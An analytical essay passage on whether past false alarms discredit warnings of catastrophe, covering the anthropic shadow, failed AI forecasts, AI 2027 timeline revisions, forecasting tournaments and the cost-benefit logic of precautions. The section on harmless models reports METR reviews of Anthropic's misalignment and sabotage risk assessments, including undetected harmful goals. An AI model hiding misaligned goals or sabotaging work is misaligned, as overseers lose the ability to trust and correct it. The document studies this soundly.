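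He accepts that the objection is strong against the most extreme claims, such as Tegmark and Bostrom's example of vacuum decay every 10,000 years, and defends only weaker forms of bias. He calculates that even under a strong shadow, the earth would probably remain naturally habitable for millions of years. He also treats the absence of nuclear war as evidence, since 75 years without one make it unlikely that such wars happen every ten years on average.

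Turchin worries more about what he calls anthropic fragility. The earth's climate, for example, may have stayed habitable by luck and now be close to a tipping point. If so, a modest human disturbance could make the earth uninhabitable, even though no natural one has done so in billions of years. This would be a serious problem for the event version of the track-record argument, but climate scientists can look for such a tipping point directly, and the case for one depends on what they find.

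Some people still use the anthropic shadow without defending it. In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, akarlin (2025) extends it to the future, reasoning that most observers belong to histories in which humanity survives. If advanced AI would otherwise kill everyone, he argues, people should take seriously the possibility that a lesser catastrophe, such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, will soon delay AI development. He says he is assuming for the sake of the hypothesis that the reasoning is valid. This version has to assume much more than the original argument did, because it counts future people as evidence about which wars will break out. One commenter compared it to believing in magic under another name.

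### Disasters that leave witnesses

Even if Thomas and Crisford are wrong, the shadow applies only to disasters that would leave nobody to observe them. When survival is certain, Q and the overconfidence factor are both 1, so there is nothing to correct. Most of the predictions on the sceptics' lists are about disasters that would have left survivors. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, billions of others would have lived to see that Paul Ehrlich was right. If European civilisation had ended in the 1940s, survivors would have remembered Stanley Baldwin's warning. A sceptic can therefore count these failed predictions in full.

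Survival hides little of the evidence about the risk of nuclear war. Suppose that nine out of ten nuclear wars would leave survivors. The overconfidence factor could then be no higher than 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and the decades of peace since 1945 would be almost unbiased evidence. Taylor reports Michael Vassar's related point that if nuclear wars were frequent but people usually rebuilt afterwards, most observers would live after the first one and could find its traces. Nobody has found traces of a nuclear war from an earlier civilisation. Near misses such as the Petrov incident also leave witnesses, so survival does not hide them.

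Some existential catastrophes would also be visible, because people living after a permanent collapse could find out that it had happened.

That leaves predictions of literal extinction, such as H. G. Wells's announcement in 1945 and the fear of the Large Hadron Collider. No one would be left to read about a correct one, so the lack of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. But readers are more likely to exist if such predictions are usually wrong, so on Thomas's view a long run of failures is still ordinary evidence against a high success rate.

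The forecaster version is the least affected, because everyone lives to see how predictions about prices, elections or new products turn out.

The anthropic shadow argument also offers only limited support for warnings about AI. Even if humanity's survival were no evidence of safety, that would not show that AI is dangerous, and anyone defending the warnings would still need other evidence that it could kill everyone. If Thomas is right, sceptics can use survival as ordinary evidence, but the most capable AI systems have existed for only a few years.

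## Whether earlier false alarms about AI discredit later ones

People have warned about AI for long enough to have a track record, and sceptics now use the forecaster version of the argument mostly against them. At the DealBook Summit panel where Sarah Guo mentioned trains and electricity, the moderator, Kevin Roose, said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world did not end. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes the essayist Casey Mock, who thinks the doomers' predictions have almost all been wrong. Marcus wants much more work on AI safety, and he fears that nobody will listen when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can, does arrive.

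Sceptics who make this charge tend to cite the same few episodes, and most of those were not predictions of catastrophe.

### Precautions that people remember as predictions

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few paragraphs of passable prose, but released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. The company released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The caution was probably excessive for GPT-2, but OpenAI had not suggested that the model threatened human survival.

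The pause letter of March 2023, organised by the Future of Life Institute, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Marcus. They asked whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization", but they gave no date and did not claim that the next model would be fatal. The companies did not pause, and no catastrophe followed. That counts against anyone who thought the next models would probably be disastrous, but much less against someone who wanted a pause because the risk was unknown, since that person had not predicted a catastrophe.

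Proposed compute thresholds are a similar case. They would apply special rules to models trained with more than a set number of calculations. In 2023 The Future Society, a think tank, proposed audits and strict security for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ calculations, and wanted developers to withdraw any they could not show to be trustworthy. Meta had already released a model above the lower figure. That figure now looks much too low, and a sceptic can fairly hold it against the think tank's judgement. But a threshold marks where inspection should start, and most of the models inspected may turn out to be safe.

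### Dates that passed

Some predictions about AI did fail. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, includes the novelist Vernor Vinge's 1993 claim that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. It also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 guess that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Yudkowsky is now one of the best-known people warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Listeners have good reason to discount any new date from him, though he has since mostly declined to give one.

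Most of the archive's other entries are hopeful. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. These failures suggest that people who work in AI expect new abilities too soon, which is a reason to distrust short deadlines. They are not evidence about how dangerous those abilities will be. Some of the predicted advances did happen, but later than expected. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39.

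The archive's title shows how its compilers chose the entries, so it can't be used to work out how often such forecasts fail.

### AI 2027

Sceptics may next add *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) to the list. In its scenario, AI takes over the work of AI researchers during 2027 and rapidly becomes far more capable than people. In one ending, companies slow down in time. In the other, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year because AGI could be delayed by decades but could not arrive much before 2027. The title makes it easy to misread the scenario as a firm prediction for 2027.

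The scenario's predictions for 2025 can already be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent. They had expected the best score on a test of fixing software bugs to reach 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. They were grading their own work, but they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so critics can regrade them.

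Their group, the AI Futures Project, has changed its expectations several times since.

| Date | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model puts the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old one did |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Forecasts become slightly shorter |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 |

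The last and largest change followed an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7, a speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 percent.

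They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The new forecast depends heavily on evidence that outsiders can't examine. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

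A sceptic can reasonably conclude that forecasters who move a date by years, twice within twelve months, don't know the date very well. But these forecasters moved it in both directions as new measurements came in, while William Miller's followers moved theirs only after it had passed. The condition about a slowdown does not make the forecast untestable, because outsiders can see whether companies have slowed down.

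Some officials judged the forecasts wrong too early. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". One disappointing product could not disprove a forecast for 2027 or later. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Stuart Russell replies that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". He is right that a danger can be real and distant. However, a warning without a date can never be proven wrong, so it can't earn its author credibility either.

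### How to score a 10 percent warning

Many recent warnings include a date and a probability. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes two from people who work on AI safety. Buck Shlegeris sees perhaps a 20 percent chance that within a year misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, will have made normal life impossible. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as once calling 10 percent within twenty years a reasonable number. The periods these forecasts cover end in November 2027, 2036 and the 2040s, so none of them has failed.

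As Mueller's joke about being 90 percent right implies, a safe decade can hardly refute a single warning of this kind. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years, and a sceptic gives 0.1 percent. A safe decade is more probable on the sceptic's view by a factor of

0.999/0.9 ≈ 1.1.

A listener who trusted the two equally at the start would put the risk at about 5 percent, halfway between their figures. After the safe decade, she should trust the sceptic slightly more, by 53 to 47, and put the risk for another decade like it at 4.8 percent. She should favour the sceptic by twenty to one only after 29 safe decades, or after 29 unrelated warnings of a 10 percent risk that all came to nothing.

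A 10 percent forecast of human extinction can be honest even though survival wouldn't refute it. One dry day doesn't refute a meteorologist who gave a 10 percent chance of rain either. But she makes hundreds of forecasts, so we can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days to which she gave 10 percent. Nobody can build up a similar record on human extinction.

Bolder warnings are easier to test. Shlegeris gave a 20 percent chance for one year, so a year in which nothing happens will favour the sceptic over him by 1.25 to one. If he then gave the same estimate every year and nothing happened for ten years, the evidence would favour the sceptic by about nine to one.

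The best way to answer Mueller is for both sides to make predictions that can be checked sooner. Suppose the worried forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that AI will replace human AI researchers by the end of 2027, and the sceptic gives 10 percent. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the sceptic by 4.5 to one (0.9/0.2), about as much as 14 safe decades would. If it does, the worried forecaster is favoured by eight to one (0.8/0.1).

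That bet would test only how fast AI is improving. Someone could be right about the speed and wrong about the danger, so the two sides also need to predict how AI systems will behave. They could predict whether a safety technique that works on one generation of models will fail on the next, or whether auditors can find a harmful goal that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. If both sides make the same predictions on all such questions, interim results won't help anyone choose between them.

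A conditional warning can be tested only if its condition is met. Bensinger and colleagues, who work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), report that its researchers expect smarter-than-human AI to cause an unprecedented catastrophe if companies develop it this decade. If nobody develops it by 2030, that forecast will be neither right nor wrong. Bensinger and colleagues also write that they would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. This prediction about timing doesn't depend on a condition, so it can turn out wrong even if the AI is never built.

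### Warnings below an unknown threshold

Critics often count the warning about each new AI model as a separate false alarm. Scott Alexander illustrated the problem with this in an essay released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). A patient wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. His doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe, but he takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns him not to go above 100 mg, but he takes 250 mg, and later 500 mg, with no ill effects. He decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that if someone expects an event eventually and says it might happen now, that "doesn't count as a failed prediction".

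A numerical example shows why the patient was wrong. Suppose that at the start there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at any dose the patient might take, and that otherwise there is a lethal dose, equally likely to be anywhere up to 2,000 mg.

| Next dose | Largest dose already survived | Chance that the next dose kills him |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | None | 2.5% |
| 250 mg | 100 mg | 3.8% |
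| 500 mg | 250 mg | 6.7% |
| 1,000 mg | 500 mg | 14% |

By the time the patient has survived 500 mg, the chance that the drug is harmless has risen from 50 to 57 percent. But each increase in dose is larger than the last, so the risk from the next one keeps growing even though the patient has survived every dose the doctor warned him about. The doctor was right to warn him each time, as long as the warning was only that the dose might be dangerous.

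Repeated false alarms should make the doctor less credible if he said more than that. If he had put the chance of death at 50 percent for each of the first three doses, the patient would have had only a one in eight chance of surviving all three, and should now trust the doctor much less. The patient should also trust him much less if he keeps predicting that the next 500 mg dose will be fatal and the patient keeps surviving it. It also matters whether the doctor can say which result would reassure him. If he expected blood tests to show liver damage at 250 mg and they were normal, he should lower his estimate of the risk at 500 mg.

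Applied to AI, this means that a warning about a much more capable model is new, while a warning about another model of the same ability mostly repeats earlier ones. Alexander's example also supposes that something important will happen at an unknown point, and the patient does eventually die, but many sceptics doubt that AI has any equivalent of a lethal dose. The example shows that safe early steps can't settle whether one exists, but someone who thinks it does still has to give reasons.

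### Why harmless models prove little about stronger ones

How much a series of harmless models should reassure people depends on why they were harmless. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October by METR researchers, examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. The researchers' best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training methods. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

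A model too weak to cause a catastrophe will not cause one, whatever its goals are. Its harmlessness is equally probable whether or not it is well-meaning, so the likelihood ratio is one and the harmlessness is no evidence about its goals. The same was true of the feedings of Russell's chicken, since the farmer would have fed it whether or not he planned to kill it. A sceptic who points out that the world survived GPT-4 is relying mostly on observations of this kind.

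The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

Past models still provide some evidence about new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. In 2025 METR also relied partly on experience with previous models when it agreed that there was little risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4. This track-record argument is much better than one based on coffee or trains, because successive models from one company have a lot in common and researchers can look for small signs of bad behaviour in each. But Anthropic's report lists as one of its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

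Reassurance based on the weakness of current models also becomes outdated as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

### The forecasting tournament

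Ball and others who use the forecaster version assume that a poor record on ordinary questions discredits a person's view of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute collected data that bear on this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

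The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, according to Longterm Wiki. Months of debate hardly brought the two groups closer together.

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had done so more severely. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

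| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results would favour the experts by about 65 to one if they were independent, but they all depend on language models having improved faster than people expected. They are a good reason to prefer the experts' views on the speed of AI progress, but they don't show who is right about extinction.

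The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Such formulas do well when most of the questions are about rare events that don't happen, so their success is not evidence that rare events never happen.

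The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the participants who had predicted the past three years best were about as worried about extinction as those who had predicted them worst. This counts against the forecaster version, and equally against defending the warnings by pointing to the good record of the people who make them.

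The finding is provisional because three years is a short time and few of the 38 questions concerned anything like a catastrophe. The next group of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent.

### The sceptics' own forecasts

Some predictions by people who doubt that AI is dangerous have also failed badly. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could explain it. His mistake about what language models could learn is closer to the present dispute than the Church's views on printing. Steven Pinker was similarly wrong to doubt that larger models would master simple sums.

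These errors should be treated the same way as Yudkowsky's. They are a reason to discount LeCun's and Pinker's confidence about what AI won be able to do, but they don't show that AI will be dangerous once it can do those things. The worried forecasters have now underestimated progress too, since the AI Futures Project considered the acceleration that METR reported so unlikely.

In the summer of 2025, Marcus listed weaknesses of language models, including counting letters, following the rules of chess and judging how likely their own beliefs are to be true. He wrote that expecting all of these problems to be solved in 24 to 36 months "beggars belief", a forecast that can be checked between the summers of 2027 and 2028. He also argued that the risk from AGI becomes relevant only if AI can outcompete human scientists and technologists, and saw no evidence of that outside menial work such as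 "autocomplete for coding". The OpenAI model that solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which Alexander cited in his open letter to Pinker, is such evidence, so by Marcus's own standard the risk is now worth discussing. His forecast about the weaknesses is more likely to hold, because it will be right if even one of them remains in 2028. But that would be weak evidence about the danger, since an AI system that miscounts letters might still be able to design a virus.

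## Why a low probability does not settle whether to act

Most people who use the track-record argument want listeners to do more than agree that a warning is probably false. They want them to stop worrying about it and to refuse to pay for precautions. That requires a further step, which sceptics seldom state:

1. The warning is probably false.
2. People can safely ignore any warning that is probably false.
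3. Therefore people can safely ignore this one.

This argument is valid, but hardly anyone accepts its second premise in daily life. Each year, roughly one American home in 400 has a fire that the fire department responds to. A warning that a particular house will burn this year is therefore almost certainly false, but it is still sensible for the owner to buy an extinguisher. She has to consider the extinguisher's price and what it might save, as well as how likely a fire is.

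### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability of a disaster and L the loss if it happens. A precaution costs C and removes a share r of the risk. On average it saves p × r × L, so it is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C.

Suppose engineers warn a town that its river may flood this year and do $1 billion of damage. Sandbags would cost $1 million and halve the chance of a flood. In millions of dollars, C is 1, r is 0.5 and L is 1,000, so the town should buy the sandbags if p is above

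1/(0.5 × 1,000) = 0.2 percent.

At that threshold, the engineers could be wrong 499 times out of 500 and the town would still break even by listening to them. If they gave 200 independent warnings of this kind, the chance that every one would fail is

0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 67 percent.

The table gives the same calculation for other probabilities.

| Chance that each warning is right | Chance that all 200 fail | Average saving per $1 million spent |
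|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | $0.5 million |
| 0.2% | 67% | $1 million |
| 0.5% | 37% | $2.5 million |
| 1% | 13% | $5 million |

The town could therefore have been right to buy sandbags every time, even if every prediction failed. After 200 failed predictions, Laplace's rule gives a 0.5 percent chance that the next one will come true, and a sceptic who accepts that figure should favour buying sandbags again. By the rule of three, the sceptic would need about 1,500 independent failed predictions to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below 0.2 percent.

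The same formula supports the sceptic's conclusion when the precaution is expensive. If the engineers wanted the town to spend $100 million on a barrier that would halve this year's risk and then wear out, the threshold would be 20 percent, and 200 failures are overwhelming evidence against a rate that high. Some of William Miller's followers left their crops to rot in 1844 because they expected the world to end before winter. A long record of failed prophecies was a good reason not to do that, even for someone who thought Miller had a small chance of being right. People who disagree about whether to take a warning seriously may have different precautions in mind.

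The formula also assumes that people care only about the average result. Homeowners pay insurers more than they expect to get back, because losing a house could ruin them. By the same reasoning, people might spend more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster from which nobody could recover, which would lower the threshold for acting further.

### Rules that are almost always right

Scott Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes people who are nearly always right but useless. One is a security guard at a pillow shop who stops checking noises because they always turn out to be the wind. His employer could replace him with a rock that has "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it. Both would be right 99.9 percent of the time, but the shop hired him to catch the robbers in the other 0.1 percent of cases.

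In another of Alexander's stories, a queen rules an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of her advisers study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm. Others secretly consult a rock with the message that the volcano is not erupting. She punishes the false alarms and promotes the confident advisers, and her successors do the same. After 500 years, only advisers who rely on the rock are left at court, and they keep reassuring the queen until the volcano erupts and kills everyone. At those odds, the chance of 500 quiet years is about 61 percent, so a court that rewards advisers for being right will probably end up with advisers who know nothing about volcanoes.

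A numerical example shows the difference between being right and being useful. Suppose the volcano erupts once in 1,000 years. Evacuating the island for a year does 1 unit of harm, and an eruption with people on the island does 1,000. An honest expert warns before the eruption and in 50 other years.

| Policy | Years in which its forecast is right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never evacuate | 999 | 1,000 |
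| Evacuate every year | 1 | 1,000 |
| Evacuate when the expert warns | 950 | 51 |

The expert is wrong 50 times as often as the rock, but following her advice costs about a twentieth as much. Her warnings are valuable only because she can learn something about the risk of an eruption from the lava. If she picked her 51 years at random, she would miss the eruption about 95 percent of the time, and the average cost of following her would be 1,000, the same as for the rock. People who issue warnings therefore need evidence that they can distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones, as well as the argument that disasters do great damage.

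Alexander also worries about false confidence. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that a threat is unreal may hear several experts agree and become 99.999 percent sure. If the experts all relied on the same rule of thumb, she has learned nothing from them, but she now thinks the threat is 100 times less likely to be real and will pay 100 times less to prevent it. Sceptics who all cite the same failed predictions can mislead their readers in this way, even when each reasons sensibly.

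He recommends the rock to anyone who is often tempted by ridiculous-sounding ideas, and objects only to experts who present its message as their own analysis. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, also says it is easy to see why everybody wants a rule that is almost always right.

### Why false alarms are common

Shermer's theory that people evolved to prefer false alarms to missed dangers depends on the second mistake being worse than the first. In his example, an ancestor hears a rustle in the grass. If she mistakes the wind for a predator (a false positive), she only moves away, and Shermer describes the result as "No harm". If she mistakes a predator for the wind (a false negative), it may eat her.

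False alarms can be justified when missing a real threat would do much more harm than responding to a false one. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, the evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse supposes that an animal uses 300 kilocalories by fleeing, and that being attacked if it stays put does harm equivalent to losing 300,000. The animal should then flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 flights are unnecessary, even though fleeing is the best policy. The proportion would be lower across all its flights, because some noises are much stronger evidence of a predator than others. Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people keep smoke detectors even though burnt toast sets them off. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, he recalls that he could not believe his calculations at first.

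Counting false alarms doesn't show whether people are too fearful or are responding correctly to a rare, severe danger. Shermer's theory does give a reason to suspect that they are too fearful. Instincts that evolved when a false alarm led to a short run may serve people badly when the precaution is a war or a ban on a useful technology.

Nesse draws a similar lesson for medicine. Because the body's defences tend to overreact, doctors can usually suppress a cough or a fever safely. But doing so occasionally causes serious harm, as when a patient takes codeine for a cough and develops pneumonia. A good doctor considers both how often coughs are excessive and whether this patient has just had surgery. In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), Nesse adds that better information can reduce false alarms without reducing safety.

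### When precautions do harm

Moving away from rustling grass takes little effort, but some precautions do great harm. In a newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argues that false alarms about catastrophe "can themselves be catastrophic". His first example is the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that many Americans feared around 1960 but that did not exist. He blames this fear for the arms race of the 1960s. The race had begun earlier, but the fear did help to justify a large increase in American missiles. His second example is the invasion of Iraq in 2003, which President Bush defended by saying that the final proof of Saddam Hussein's nuclear programme might be a mushroom cloud. Inspectors later found no active programme.

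Pinker's objection requires a change to the formula. If h is the chance that the precaution itself causes a disaster as large as the one it is meant to prevent, it is worth taking only if

(p × r − h) × L > C.

If a catastrophe has a 0.5 percent chance of happening and a precaution would halve that chance, the precaution removes a risk of 0.25 percent. If the precaution itself adds a 0.3 percent risk of equal harm, it does more harm than good even if it is free. This is a strong argument against starting a war to prevent another war, but a much weaker argument against funding research, which usually adds little risk.

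His second objection is that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". He thinks that climate change and nuclear war are real dangers and that people will take them less seriously if they are listed alongside far-fetched ones. With a finite budget, passing the threshold is not enough. If the town's sandbags save $2.5 million for every million spent, and a vaccination programme would save $10 million for every million, the town should pay for the vaccines first. A hundred precautions that each took 1 percent of the world's income would also use up all of it, even if each was worth its cost on its own.

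Pinker's third objection is that people who expect doom may give up. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought that our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the world's future looked so grim that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* replies that fear can also motivate people, and its author gives his own career as an example. Neither piece of evidence is strong, because the survey doesn't show that the pessimists would have done more for the world if they had been hopeful, and the reply relies on one person's experience.

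Pinker and the reply to him disagree less about what to do than this exchange suggests. Pinker wants people to rank threats and work on the serious ones, and he mentions asteroid tracking as one way technology makes humanity safer. Astronomers have now found more than 90 percent of the near-earth asteroids over a kilometre across, and none of them is on course to hit the earth in the next century. The search was worthwhile even though a collision was always improbable, because it cost little and could have revealed one in time to prevent it. The reply similarly argues that the mere possibility of very bad outcomes justifies "modest resources" for investigating them.

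John Mueller, who compiled one of the longest lists of failed alarms, has used the formula to argue against precautions. He and the engineer Mark Stewart examined the extra money the United States spent on domestic security in the decade after the attacks of September 2001, a total of more than $1 trillion. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), they accuse officials of "probability neglect", meaning that they concentrated on the worst case and paid little attention to how likely it was. An article on Nieman Watchdog gives the test as p × L × r, the probability of a successful attack times the losses times the reduction in risk. Mueller and Stewart estimated that, to justify its cost, the spending would have had to stop as many as 1,667 attacks a year like the attempted Times Square bombing of 2010, or more than four a day.

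Mueller and Stewart argue in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* that nobody can judge a security measure without considering the probability of an attack, the losses it would cause and how much the measure would reduce the risk. This is a much better argument than a list of failed predictions. A sceptic who wants people to ignore a warning about AI needs similar estimates of all three, and the record of past warnings helps only with the probability.

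### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If L can be as large as anyone likes, the formula justifies almost any sacrifice, even when p is tiny. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that people should bet on God's existence because the reward would be infinite. In the thought experiment, an unarmed stranger demands a woman's wallet and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if she refuses. She thinks the chance that he can do it is only one in a billion. But a billionth of a trillion deaths is 1,000 deaths, so by the formula she should hand over the wallet. If she still refuses, he can threaten to kill more people.

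Sceptics can fairly object that, if the future might contain trillions of people, some arguments about extinction would justify a precaution against almost any predicted end of the world, including Harold Camping's.

One reply is that the woman has no more reason to think the stranger will kill a trillion people if she refuses than if she pays, so the two possibilities cancel out, however large the number. The reply works when there is no evidence either way, but not when there is evidence that a particular action makes disaster more likely.

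Another reply is to ignore any probability below some limit, but a large risk can be made up of many small ones. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon proposed a limit of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within a day, which such men do not worry about. The chance of being killed on one short drive is far below that, so a driver who applied Buffon's limit to each trip would never wear a seat belt, although about one American in a hundred eventually dies in a road accident.

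There is no agreed solution, but the problem is much less serious for probabilities such as 0.2 or 0.5 percent, which insurers deal with every day. It is most serious when p is too small for anyone to estimate. Pinker's complaint that such figures mostly reflect the assessor's confidence is then a good reason to distrust the result, because a small error in p, multiplied by an enormous L, changes the answer completely. Many who warn about AI give probabilities of 10 percent or more, so a sceptic who compares them to the mugger must first show that the true figure is tiny.

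### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Even if every warning is worth heeding on its own, a series of false alarms may lead people to ignore the next one. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the formula to Aesop's fable. Answering the boy's call costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour. A wolf would take perhaps three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The boy should therefore call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, even though as many as 90 percent of his alarms may then be false. The villagers stopped coming after only about two thirds of his alarms had been false. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

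Tornado warnings in the United States provide the best field evidence on how false alarms affect people, because about three quarters of the warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths per tornado were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 percent higher. If false alarms were the cause, some of these people died because earlier false alarms had led them to ignore a correct warning.

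Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe how people responded. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 households within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or done anything else to protect themselves. Trainor and colleagues estimated that a false-alarm rate ten percentage points higher reduced the odds of acting by about 18 percent. Yet people's impressions of how common false alarms were bore little relation to the actual rate. Nearly two thirds rated them 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although the true rate in most areas was over 50 percent. Only 11 percent of the households approached took part, and the researchers urge caution, noting that most earlier research, including studies of hurricanes and floods, had found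 no such effect.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), found none either. In four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, a county's false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. Those who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, avoided some of the difficulties of comparing counties by running a laboratory experiment. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night, using advice that was a false alarm more often for some than for others. More false alarms made people less willing to follow the advice, but the effect was moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included*.

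The effect is therefore probably real but modest, at least for weather. It may be larger for warnings of extinction, since people in tornado country know that tornadoes happen. Either way, the effect is a drawback of issuing weak warnings, not evidence that the next warning is false.

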